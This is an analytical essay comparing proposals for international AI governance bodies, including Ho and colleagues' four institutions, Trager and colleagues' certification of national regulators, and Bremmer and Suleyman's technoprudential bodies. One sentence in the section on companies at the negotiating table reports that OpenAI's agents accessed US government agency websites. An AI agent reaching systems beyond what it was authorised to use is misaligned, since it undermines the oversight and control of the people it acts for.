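Governments have since tried both, with the fairly informal International AI Safety Report and the more representative UN panel. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) doubted that an "IPCC for AI" was viable, because the IPCC grew out of decades of cooperation between climate scientists and AI had nothing similar. They were too pessimistic about whether governments would create such a body, but may still prove right to doubt its authority, since the United States opposed the UN panel's membership list.

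The evidence is also still patchy. In a message introducing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

Also, not every new body aims to provide a buffer between scientists and interested parties. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the AI for Good Global Commission, which pairs chief executives with heads of state. Such a commission may be useful in other ways, but it can hardly be a neutral judge of evidence about the executives' own products.

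### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

The Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its members could be governments alone, or governments together with companies and civil society. The precedents are ICAO, FATF and the International Telecommunication Union, with the IAEA as a further precedent if the monitoring became strict.

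Common standards would save each national regulator from working out its own tests, put pressure on countries that have no standards, and make it easier for companies to sell the same model in several places. Practical help matters because a small country can easily copy a good law and still have nobody who knows how to evaluate a model.

International negotiations are slow, and slower with more members, so Ho and colleagues doubt that standards would keep up with frontier AI, which changes quickly and unpredictably. They suggest working with faster expert bodies and letting a small group of leading or like-minded countries deal with urgent risks first. But countries that had no part in writing the rules may be reluctant to accept them later.

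Nuclear history supports both sides of this trade-off. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. According to one, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance. The same work credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty's success to the superpowers' shared interest in stopping further spread, which arose only once each was vulnerable to the other. So a small group can write rules that most of the world later accepts, but the group probably has to include the main rivals.

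The organisation would also have trouble deciding which systems to cover. Ho and colleagues want it to focus on advanced systems that pose global risks, but note that billions of people already use AI and that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. A threshold set at the level of the best model of July 2023 would soon have covered ordinary office software. The paper suggests no compute figure or capability test, so this design also lacks a clear threshold for coverage.

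Ho and colleagues conclude that the organisation may be valuable if AI poses global risks that countries cannot defend against on their own with technical measures. They do not know which procedures would make it both legitimate and effective.

### From self-reporting to data centre inspections

The least intrusive kind of monitoring is self-reporting, which the Paris climate agreement relies on. For AI, developers might register their large training runs. ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization go further and check whether a country has adopted the right rules, and in some cases whether it enforces them. The most intrusive option that Ho and colleagues mention is to detect and inspect large data centres, roughly as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. They attribute this idea to "some observers" and don't quite endorse it.

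These methods detect different failures. An audit of the national regulator would show if it had only three employees and had never visited a data centre, but would probably miss a model the army was secretly training in a facility unknown to the regulator. Finding that facility would take inspectors with the right to search for it, which the governments with the most to hide are least likely to grant.

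Governments might be reluctant to sign a strict agreement, such as an arms control treaty for AI, for fear that others would cheat and that inspectors would pass state secrets to an adversary. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring, perhaps by AI, could examine a training run closely without exposing the secrets. They also think that countries would have to negotiate inspections, because they could not learn enough from their own satellites and other intelligence. In past negotiations, governments agreed on inspections for chemical weapons after a hard argument, but failed to agree on them for biological weapons.

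*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a more basic objection. It lists the four institutions among several proposals that depend on technology not yet reliable enough for regulators, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a developer trained a model within the rules. This is a strong objection to strict monitoring between rivals, but a much weaker one to the rest of the scheme, because a scientific panel or an ICAO-style audit needs no new chips.

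Hatz also reports a more hopeful view from a researcher who studied how countries verify nuclear arms control. He concluded that the difficulties with AI might be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if inspectors focus on hardware and someone develops the methods in advance.

### Why a country would join

The Governance Organization would achieve little if countries ignored it, so Ho and colleagues look for reasons countries might take part. The simplest is that their governments agree about the danger. Money and technical help would attract some of those that don't. Many countries that are not full members of FATF apply its standards anyway, because they see them as in their own interest.

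Ho and colleagues also suggest stronger incentives, which would work on very different countries:

- **Access to AI technology.** Members could use advanced models that outsiders could not. This might appeal to a country with no AI industry. It offers almost nothing to the United States or China, which build their own.
- **Access to compute.** A few countries dominate cloud computing and the supply of advanced chips, so they could reserve both for members. Almost every country would feel this, but it puts the incentive in the hands of those few governments, which may prefer to use it for other purposes.
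- **Import restrictions.** Members could refuse AI from countries that the organisation had not certified, much as governments close their airspace to airlines from countries with poor aviation oversight. This would put pressure on the countries that export AI, which are the ones that matter most for safety. But a government that bans the best foreign model also deprives its own hospitals and businesses of it.

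*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a separate proposal published the month after Ho and colleagues' paper, develops the idea of certification backed by trade penalties. The two papers share three authors.

Later researchers have tended to pick one incentive and build on it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) also proposes four institutions, but they differ from those of Ho and colleagues. National regulators would oversee frontier AI, and an international agency would certify the regulators. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips, and the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Access to chips is the main reason to take part in all four. This makes the scheme more coherent than one that offers several incentives, but less neutral, because the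 countries that control the chips would run the joint project. China would have good reason to see the scheme as an extension of American export controls.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an incentive that Ho and colleagues do not discuss. It would continuously rate each country's participation and tie the rating to the country's international reputation, partly to discourage withdrawals. FATF's lists are somewhat similar, but they hurt countries because banks act on them. A bad rating for AI cooperation would need some similar consequence before a large country cared.

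### The Frontier AI Collaborative

The Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies to buy, adapt or build advanced AI for people the market serves badly. Ho and colleagues say a commercial model may handle these people's language poorly or cost too much. To protect trade secrets, its developer may also restrict access so tightly that local programmers can't build what they need.

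The main precedents are Gavi, which brings vaccines to poorer countries, and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts and sometimes promises in advance to buy a vaccine if a company develops it. The Collaborative could likewise promise to buy, say, a medical assistant that works well in Lao, and pay only if the product passed a test. That would be far cheaper than training its own frontier model. Ho and colleagues cite a report on a four-year, $5 billion plan by Anthropic as an indication of what staying at the frontier cost in 2023.

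Ho and colleagues call the Collaborative's second purpose more speculative. The Collaborative might hold powerful AI on behalf of a broad coalition, somewhat as the IAEA's fuel bank holds uranium. The coalition could offer access in return for a promise to regulate AI strictly or limit its military use. It could also repair security holes in critical infrastructure, or study dangerous capabilities before they became common. A race between the great powers might matter less if nobody fell too far behind.

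Each purpose has its own problem. Access to AI alone does little for a village without reliable electricity, so the Collaborative would also have to invest in schools, infrastructure and local businesses. Donors might then reasonably ask whether they could do more good with the same money elsewhere. A model capable of defending the world against dangerous AI would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands, and the more countries had it, the more likely it would be to leak. Ho and colleagues suggest tightly controlling model weights and perhaps excluding countries likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends.

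Ho and colleagues conclude that the Collaborative may be a workable way to spread benefits, though not necessarily the best one. They are unsure whether it could hold powerful technology safely.

The paper also doesn't address a problem of timing. Access to the Collaborative's models is meant to persuade countries to accept safety rules, but only excellent models would be a good incentive, and sharing those is safe only once the rules are in force. Starting with modest, harmless tools would avoid the danger but give countries much less reason to sign.

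The nearest thing to the Collaborative today is a Chinese initiative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it, with headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. Guterres attended the ceremony, according to CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

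A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its planned design with 14 other institutions and agreements. They scored how strongly each one's founding text stresses certain principles, and combined the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's panel and dialogue scored 0, and the international network of AI safety institutes scored −1. On a separate scale from 0 to 2 for closing the gap between rich and poor countries, WAICO scored 2 and the network scored 0. Only one other item in the sample, a 2023 Chinese declaration, was open to every state and also leaned towards sovereignty and development.

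The index is weak here because it treats development and safety as opposites. An institution like the Collaborative, which would offer access on condition of safety, could score 0, and so could one that promoted neither. Still, the comparison suggests that access to AI and safety commitments are ending up in different institutions with different members. WAICO's plans required only that members be sovereign states. If a country can get good models and training from WAICO without promising anything about safety, it has much less reason to accept a Collaborative's safety conditions to get them. The size of this effect depends on what WAICO provides, and at the time of the comparison it had no known budget or voting rules.

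### The AI Safety Project

The Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them a great deal of compute and access to advanced models to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. The precedents are CERN and ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Companies and countries are likely to spend too little on safety research because others benefit from it for free. A joint project would share the cost. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and membership to broaden later.

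CERN attracts physicists because it has a machine they can't find anywhere else. In AI, the companies have the best equipment, which causes the Safety Project's two main difficulties. Taking safety researchers out of the companies might leave the people who build frontier models with less expert advice, and might cut the researchers off from the systems they study. Ho and colleagues would let company researchers hold joint appointments. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) supports a similar project and the same remedy, but adds that companies might do less safety research of their own if someone else was doing it, a problem that joint appointments would do little to solve.

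The other difficulty is getting access to the models. A visiting researcher might copy the weights, imitate the model by collecting its answers, or learn how to rebuild it. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse access, and a leak could also spread dangerous technology.

Ho and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to match researchers' access to a model to the kind of research they are doing. A researcher can test whether a model will help with a cyberattack by sending it questions over the internet. Studying how a model works internally requires its weights, but an older, less sensitive model is often enough. Much of the research could then go ahead without anyone outside the company seeing the weights of its newest model. This approach would not cover research on problems that appear only inside the newest models, and those problems may be the most important.

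The Safety Project would get access to models through agreements with developers. Ho and colleagues do not propose a law to compel access, so a company could withhold the model that most needed study. They also leave open whether the project would be the most effective way to do safety research.

### How later researchers used the scheme

The paper has been useful mainly for showing how other people's proposals relate to its four institutions. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) say their consortium would do much of the Governance Organization's work and a little of the Commission's. They argue that the bodies Ho and colleagues list as already building consensus, such as the OECD and the G7, cover too many subjects to evaluate models properly. Hatz groups the paper with other designs that borrow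 from several institutions, an approach many researchers prefer to copying the IAEA or any other single body.

Roberts and colleagues are the most thorough critics of this whole approach, though they cite the paper only for its account of AI's risks. They argue that governments don't trust each other on AI because they see it as a source of economic and military advantage, and that international institutions were already struggling with too many members and overlapping mandates. New institutions, they say, would add to the overlap. At least four bodies were already writing technical standards for AI, which let companies "forum shop", or choose the body that suited them. Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen existing institutions. For example, the G20 could ask the OECD for expert work on AI, as it has done on international tax.

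This objection weakens the case for the four institutions more than the case for the eight functions. Ho and colleagues had already said that existing organisations could fill the roles, and the OECD could plausibly set standards or build consensus. It is harder to think of an existing organisation that could inspect data centres or run a CERN-sized laboratory. Roberts and colleagues answer that conditions for founding such bodies are poor. The IAEA was founded when governments were creating many international institutions, and it gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

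*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is even more sceptical about global institutions in general. It questions how anyone could police limits on AI without worldwide surveillance, and recommends that the United States concentrate on rules at home. It also argues that chances for international agreement may be brief, and that a country with working rules can seize them. This is sensible advice for the United States, but it offers little to the many countries that will use frontier AI without ever hosting a company that makes it.

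Other researchers have asked which functions need an international body. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* compares nine policy areas, using tests such as whether harm crosses borders and whether companies can escape a rule by moving. It finds strong benefits from cooperation on model evaluations, incident monitoring and oversight of companies that rent out compute. The benefits are lower or mixed for distributing chips and reducing bias. These findings fit the Governance Organization's work quite well but give less support to a Collaborative that hands out hardware.

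### Who performs the eight functions now

As of December 2026, building scientific consensus is the only one of the eight functions for which governments have set up bodies close to those Ho and colleagues described.

Several organisations set standards, as they did in 2023, but following them is mostly voluntary. Help with applying them is scarcer than the standards themselves. Roberts and colleagues note that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but well over a year later fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put it into practice.

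The network of AI safety institutes does some joint testing and research, but it has neither a laboratory nor a budget like CERN's. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South. It also criticizes the network because none of the institutes has a mandate to monitor AI systems already in use. A faulty credit-scoring system at a bank in Nairobi would fall outside their work. It would probably have fallen outside the Governance Organization's work too, because Ho and colleagues wanted that body to concentrate on global threats.

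WAICO may in time give poorer countries better access to AI. Some such body is needed, since 118 of the UN's 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, according to a UN count repeated in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Companies, rather than any international organisation, still develop frontier AI.

Governments restrict one input, advanced chips, through national export controls. No international body manages these controls or checks whether countries and companies follow safety standards for frontier AI, even through a compulsory register of large training runs, the mildest method Ho and colleagues list.

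## Trager and colleagues' organization to certify national regulators

In August 2023 a group led by Robert Trager of the University of Oxford proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The IAIO would certify countries rather than companies. Each company would answer to its national regulator, and its country would need a certificate to trade freely in AI with the other members. The design is built around refusing imports from countries with poor AI oversight, an idea that Ho and colleagues had listed among several.

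Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization to certify national regulators, an approach they call jurisdictional certification. They borrowed it from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Another author, Anka Reuel, had joined Gary Marcus four months earlier in calling for a voluntary agency with no trigger.

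### From minimum standards to a trade ban

Governments would first agree on minimum standards. They could go on disagreeing about privacy, for example, as long as they agreed on how to handle shared dangers to public safety. As an illustration, Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that every certified country would have to require:

- **For models:** A company would need a licence to develop and deploy a model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to describe the data, the training procedure and the hardware to its regulator before it started.
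- **For companies:** A company that used more than a certain amount of compute would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had obeyed the rules in the past.
- **For data centres:** An operator with more than, say, 1,000 data-centre chips could not rent them to unlicensed companies. It would also have to account for every chip it bought and report customers who were training frontier models.

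Neither OpenAI nor Ho and colleagues had put a number on their thresholds. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, and a thousand A100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would need about 93 days to reach it. The two sample numbers fit together fairly well, because a data centre too small to need a licence would take more than three months to train a model that needs one. A company could still split a training run between several small data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators consider how close together the chips are and how fast the connections between them are, and adjust the FLOP figure as algorithms improve.

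Next, the IAIO's auditors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, though its own government would still impose any penalties.

The IAIO would then grant or refuse the certificate, but it would have no further powers. Member governments would enforce its decisions by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to those countries.

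In the weaker version, each member decides whether to adopt the trade bans, while in the stronger one, a country must write them into law before it can get a certificate. Penalties for breaking international agreements often fail because each government would rather leave the burden of imposing them to another. Under the stronger version, the penalty would be automatic, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it. But this version would be harder to launch, and Trager and colleagues concede that if one large market left, others might follow.

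### Keeping secrets and choosing a board

An international inspector who examines a frontier model closely enough to judge its safety may learn how to build one. Under the IAIO, national regulators would inspect the models instead, so most of the secrets would stay within each country.

The IAIO would still need some sensitive knowledge to write good standards. To set a FLOP threshold, its staff would have to know roughly how efficient the best algorithms were, and a company that had just made training ten times more efficient would not want rival governments to find out. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which limits foreign intelligence reports to a few staff and punishes leaks. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining why, though the authors admit that this would be less persuasive. They also admit that such procedures probably won't solve the problem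 completely.

Trager and colleagues leave open whether the International AI Organization (IAIO) should be a UN agency, an independent nonprofit or a partnership with companies. It would not need a treaty, because countries would enforce its standards through their own trade laws. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the proposal, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start it. Its board could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for those most advanced in nuclear technology, but other countries would also need a voice.

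The full proposal called for agreement on the organisation's structure within six months of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. This was ambitious, but 52 governments had negotiated aviation's Chicago Convention in about a month in 1944. The countries at the summit did not take up the proposal.

### Why the design excludes military AI

The certificate would cover all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues thought governments should try to control military AI too, but gave three reasons for starting with civilian systems. First, private companies were building most of the leading models, and in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with roughly $3 billion from the US government. Second, several countries were already writing civilian rules that an international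 body could build on, while arms control is usually slow and often fails. Third, they hoped that methods tested on companies would later help to monitor armies.

AI regulations often exclude military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act exempts systems sold only for military, defence or national security purposes, and that similar exemptions recur across the countries it covers. Governments often do not publish the rules for those systems.

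The exclusion could let a government avoid the audit by moving its most dangerous project into the defence ministry, and the country might still keep its certificate.

### How a bad rating hurts a country

In aviation, for example, ICAO cannot ground anyone's planes, so the pressure to meet its standards comes from governments with large markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own checks of foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it found that Mexico's regulator fell short and lowered the country's rating, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021). Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names.

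Mexico got its rating back 28 months later, after working with the FAA. By then its three main airlines had about 27% of the US-Mexico market, down from 32% before the downgrade, according to Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). A critic quoted by Courthouse News gave a much larger drop, from around 35% to between 16% and 18%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rating, since travel was also recovering from the pandemic. But one would expect Mexican airlines to lose share while only US airlines could open new routes.

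FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, relies on banks more than on governments. The G7 countries created it, and it evaluates each country's laws and how well they work in practice. It then publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses by set dates, and a "black list" of countries that have not done enough and are not cooperating. FATF (2026) describes removing countries from the grey list after visits confirmed their progress. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to examine dealings with Myanmar more carefully.

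Grey-listing does not legally restrict transactions, but it makes large banks wary, because dealing with a listed country brings more checks and more risk of trouble with their own regulators. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of publication, which suggests that the listing itself matters as well as the weaknesses that led to it. Countries recover only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list.

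The size of the effect is uncertain. Some earlier studies found almost no effect, while *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, by the law firm White & Case, cites an estimate of 7.6% of GDP. The pressure does seem to change laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell, and Lagarda and Verastegui cite researchers who argue that listing can trap poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI regulator set up only to satisfy auditors would also comply only superficially.

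FATF is also an imperfect precedent for AI. Thousands of banks enforce FATF's lists out of self-interest, without waiting for a government to impose a ban. AI has no similar network, though a few cloud companies and chip makers might do some of the enforcement.

### A small country without a certificate

Suppose a small country has a data centre with 20,000 A100 chips, which the operator rents to foreign companies. The country has a good licensing law, but its regulator has three employees and has never asked who the customers are. At 40% of top speed, the data centre could train a model using 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days. The IAIO's auditors conclude that nobody enforces the law, so they refuse the certificate.

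If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, the full data centre earns about $350 million a year. Customers who want to sell their models in certified countries now have to leave, because those countries only accept AI trained under a certified regulator. If those customers rent 80% of the chips, the operator loses $280 million a year. The operator also can't easily replace chips that wear out. A local company that exports drones running on a locally trained model loses most of its foreign buyers.

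The government could recover this business by letting the IAIO monitor the data centre on its behalf. This would be well worth the money even if it cost $10 million a year.

The result is worse if the government refuses. The customers most likely to stay are those who chose the country for its weak rules, and the operator now has 16,000 idle chips to offer them cheaply. Export bans would stop the data centre from growing but would leave it the chips it has. Certification therefore works rather poorly on a country that is content to sell only to non-members, though it works well on one that wants to sell to members.

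### Would the trade bans be legal?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid governments from discriminating between trading partners, but they allow exceptions for health, safety and national security. Trager and colleagues expect that the bans may have to pass the WTO's "necessity test", in which a panel weighs how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade, and asks whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think bans based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they reduced the danger.

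The hardest part for the IAIO is the search for a less restrictive measure, because certifying products is an obvious alternative. The ban would cover a harmless translation app from an uncertified country as well as a model that helps people make weapons. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends certifying both individual AI products and how companies manage their systems, with countries recognising each other's certificates. A company with safe products could then export them even if its national regulator was inadequate.

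Testing the finished product can't show whether the developer protected the weights from theft or is also training something more dangerous. The IAIO's defenders can fairly make this point about frontier models, but not about the translation app. The bans would be easier to justify if they covered only products that use models above the FLOP threshold.

Members could also write the bans into trade agreements with each other. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet*, prefer such agreements to the WTO, which governments designed mainly for trade in goods. But an agreement between members would not stop an excluded country from complaining to the WTO.

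Even a legal ban can be disguised protectionism. The critic in Courthouse News argued that the FAA's technical findings about Mexico hid economic motives. That accusation would be harder to sustain against an independent IAIO than against the governments of large markets grading their own competitors, provided that those governments did not control the IAIO's board.

### Finding the AI inside a product

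A customs officer can't see which model runs inside a camera or where it was trained. In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, Anupam Chander imagines a city where companies in China, the United States and Singapore run the systems that control the traffic signals and route the garbage trucks, and residents hardly know they are importing AI.

Trager and colleagues point to a similar problem in the timber trade. Nobody can tell responsibly harvested wood from other wood by looking at it, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies every business that handles the wood on its way to the shop. An AI developer could likewise pass on a signed record of where it trained a model, and each later seller could add to the record.

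Such records work best when the buyer can check them with the original developer. They work badly for models whose weights anyone can download, because a company in a certified country could adjust a model from an uncertified country and present it as its own. The proposed import rule would also cover AI used in developing a product, which may leave no trace in the product itself, as when engineers design a valve with an uncertified chatbot.

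The export bans would be much easier to enforce than the import bans. Chips are physical objects that few companies make, and Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of chip owners, with a unique number for each chip. A certificate required to buy chips might therefore matter more than one required to sell goods, at least to countries that couldn't make their own chips.

### Would anyone refuse a certificate to a great power?

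The precedents are discouraging. No great power is on FATF's black list, and Lagarda and Verastegui find that the harm from grey-listing falls mostly on emerging and developing economies. When the United States lowered Mexico's aviation rating, the decision had force because Mexico lost access to the American market.

If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, the other members would have to give up American models and everything that relied on them. American organisations produced 16 significant machine-learning systems in 2022, while British ones produced 8 and Chinese ones 3, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce. The ban would probably hurt many members more than it hurt the United States.

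Trager and colleagues' main reply is the automatic penalty. A minister reluctant to confront Washington or Beijing would not have to make a new decision to do so, because the law would already require the ban. But this moves the pressure to an earlier stage, because the auditors and the governments on the board would know the consequences of the auditors' verdict. Trager and colleagues themselves say that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power.

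The scheme could still achieve a lot if the United States and China both wanted it. Each could hold the other to the standards by threatening its sales, and smaller countries would have a strong reason to follow. Without at least one of the two, the members would have little trade to withhold as a penalty.

### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Governments have not set up the IAIO. Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal is the main attempt to develop the scheme. It would reward certification with access to advanced chips, which avoids having to look for AI inside products. Another approach would extend existing arrangements for product certificates. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* notes that international networks already help countries recognise each other's accredited certifiers, but that these networks would need to be extended to AI.

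Researchers have also begun to grade countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades how well a country governs AI agents on a scale from D to S. An S requires rules for agents, limits on their permissions, human oversight, records of what they do, and evidence that a regulator has acted. The same work also covers whether a country reviews foreign AI services before or while they operate in its market. An IAIO auditor would check the same sorts of things but could ask the regulator for its files, whereas the researchers rely on public searches, and a low grade from them has no effect on trade.

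## Bremmer and Suleyman's three bodies modelled on climate science, arms control and finance

*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, August 2023) proposed that AI companies themselves attend international summits and sign the agreements. Trager and colleagues' scheme, published the same month, would reach companies only through their national regulators. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted at least three new bodies: a scientific panel, an arms control arrangement between the United States and China, and a crisis board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

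The article appeared in Foreign Affairs, an American journal with many readers in government. Ian Bremmer had founded Eurasia Group, which advises clients on political risk. Mustafa Suleyman had left DeepMind and was running a start-up, Inflection AI. The plan would bring companies of this kind into the negotiations, and the article mentions that Suleyman led one.

### Companies at the negotiating table

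Bremmer and Suleyman argue that big technology companies now hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. They call this order "technopolar". Outside China, a handful of companies decide what the leading models can do and who may use them, and hardly anyone else understands how the models work. Lawmakers are slow by comparison. The EU, for example, took a decade or more to regulate social media and other online platforms. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that an agreement that left the companies out would be bound to fail.

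Governments would deal with some subjects without the companies and would always keep a final veto over policy, so the companies would not become the equals of states.

That veto gives governments limited protection, because they can use it to block a rule but not to make a company accept one. If an agreement binds Google only after Google signs it, Google has a veto too. Governments could pass a law to bind the company without its consent, but then its signature would add only its expertise and a public promise. Those are worth having, but getting them doesn't require a new theory of sovereignty.

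In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, Bremmer and Suleyman later admitted that bringing companies into high diplomacy might be close to unprecedented. They could have cited the International Labour Organization as a precedent. Since 1919, each member country has sent two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate. All four can vote on new labour treaties, but only governments can ratify them. An AI body built this way would let companies help write the rules, but no single company could refuse them.

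Later events only partly support the idea that companies have escaped state control. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could hardly have done if it had lost control of its companies. But in September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Görgen. The US government can overrule a company once it knows what to stop, but it relies on the companies for that knowledge. Smaller countries have much less power over them. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* warns that companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models, and "technopolar" seems a fair description of those states' position.

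### What technoprudentialism means

Bremmer and Suleyman call their approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential policy, the oversight of risks to the financial system as a whole. An ordinary bank inspector checks whether one bank can pay its debts, while a macroprudential regulator also considers what would happen if every bank did the same sensible thing at once. In a panic, for example, each bank may sell assets to raise cash, which pushes prices down and weakens all the others, so the system can fail even though no bank has been reckless.

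A technoprudential regulator would look for AI risks to global stability and try to reduce them before they do damage, without giving up AI's benefits. For example, hospitals, banks and power companies in forty countries might rely on the same model when someone finds a serious flaw in it. Each may have tested the model properly for its own purposes, but without such a regulator, nobody would have been responsible for noticing that they all depended on it.

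Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a one-page companion to the article, claims that financial oversight stays largely above geopolitics because everyone recognises its importance, and that AI oversight would do the same. This is the weakest part of the analogy. A banking crash in New York costs China money, so both governments want to prevent it. But Bremmer and Suleyman write that the US and China each see AI as a zero-sum contest and fear the other's lead more than the technology. It is hard to see how regulators could stay above a rivalry over the technology they regulate.

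The authors want five principles to guide the new institutions:

- Precautionary: regulators should prevent harm rather than clean up after it. The developer of a system above "some reasonable threshold" of risk should have to prove that it is safe.
- Agile: the rules should change as AI changes, because nobody can specify them fully in advance.
- Inclusive: companies should take part, and so should scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society.
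- Impermeable: the rules should cover every country and every step from making chips to using the finished product.
- Targeted: regulators should match the tool to the risk. Voluntary guidance may be enough in one case, while another calls for strict controls on who can buy chips.

Eurasia Group's *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023) defends agility on the grounds that public institutions often "calcify". The worry is fair, but an inclusive institution is likely to calcify sooner, because rules take longer to change when more parties have to agree, and a company that dislikes a change gains from the delay. The precautionary principle also depends on where the "reasonable threshold" is, and the paper gives neither a number nor a test for it.

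### A scientific panel and a pact on chips

The scientific body is the least controversial of the three. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) calls it the Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence and says the United Nations would convene it. Like the IPCC, it would publish regular assessments of the state of AI and its risks, to give negotiators a common set of facts. It would also forecast scenarios and consider policy solutions. The UN has since set up a scientific panel that does much of this.

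The US–China arrangement would be far harder to set up. Bremmer and Suleyman thought the two governments might cooperate to slow the spread of systems that could threaten the authority of any state, including their own. A third party would propose guardrails and police them. Verification would focus on advanced chips and data centres, since these are physical and located in relatively few places.

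The article does not name the third party or say what inspectors would count. In Eurasia Group's version, the two countries "and their largest technology companies" would set up the verification, with no third party. That is closer to the Cold War precedent in one respect, because American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under treaties between the two governments. A neutral inspector would be more like the IAEA. An American company that helped run the inspections might learn its Chinese competitors' secrets, so Beijing would have reason to prefer a neutral inspector, if it accepted any inspector.

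Bremmer and Suleyman reject nuclear arms control as a model earlier in the same article. They write that AI systems are far easier to develop, steal and copy than nuclear weapons, that private companies control them, and that the comparison "looks ever more out of date". Timing mostly reconciles these objections with their proposal for inspections, as it did in the dispute over OpenAI's inspectorate. The objections concern models already trained, while inspectors would check chips and data centres before training. The crisis board would deal with models that had already spread.

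The harder problem is that controls on chips might help for only a few years. Bremmer and Suleyman report that open-source teams had matched GPT-3 within three years, using models less than one-sixtieth of its size. They expected future models to become openly available two or three years after the leading laboratories built them. On those figures, inspecting the largest data centres would delay the spread of a dangerous capability but wouldn't prevent it. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to prepare defences. By December Bremmer and Suleyman were more pessimistic, writing in F&D that monitoring and verification would be even more challenging for AI than they had been for nuclear weapons 30 years earlier.

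### How the Financial Stability Board works

Bremmer and Suleyman call their crisis board the Geotechnology Stability Board, and it is the most original of the three bodies. They based its name and much of its structure on the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

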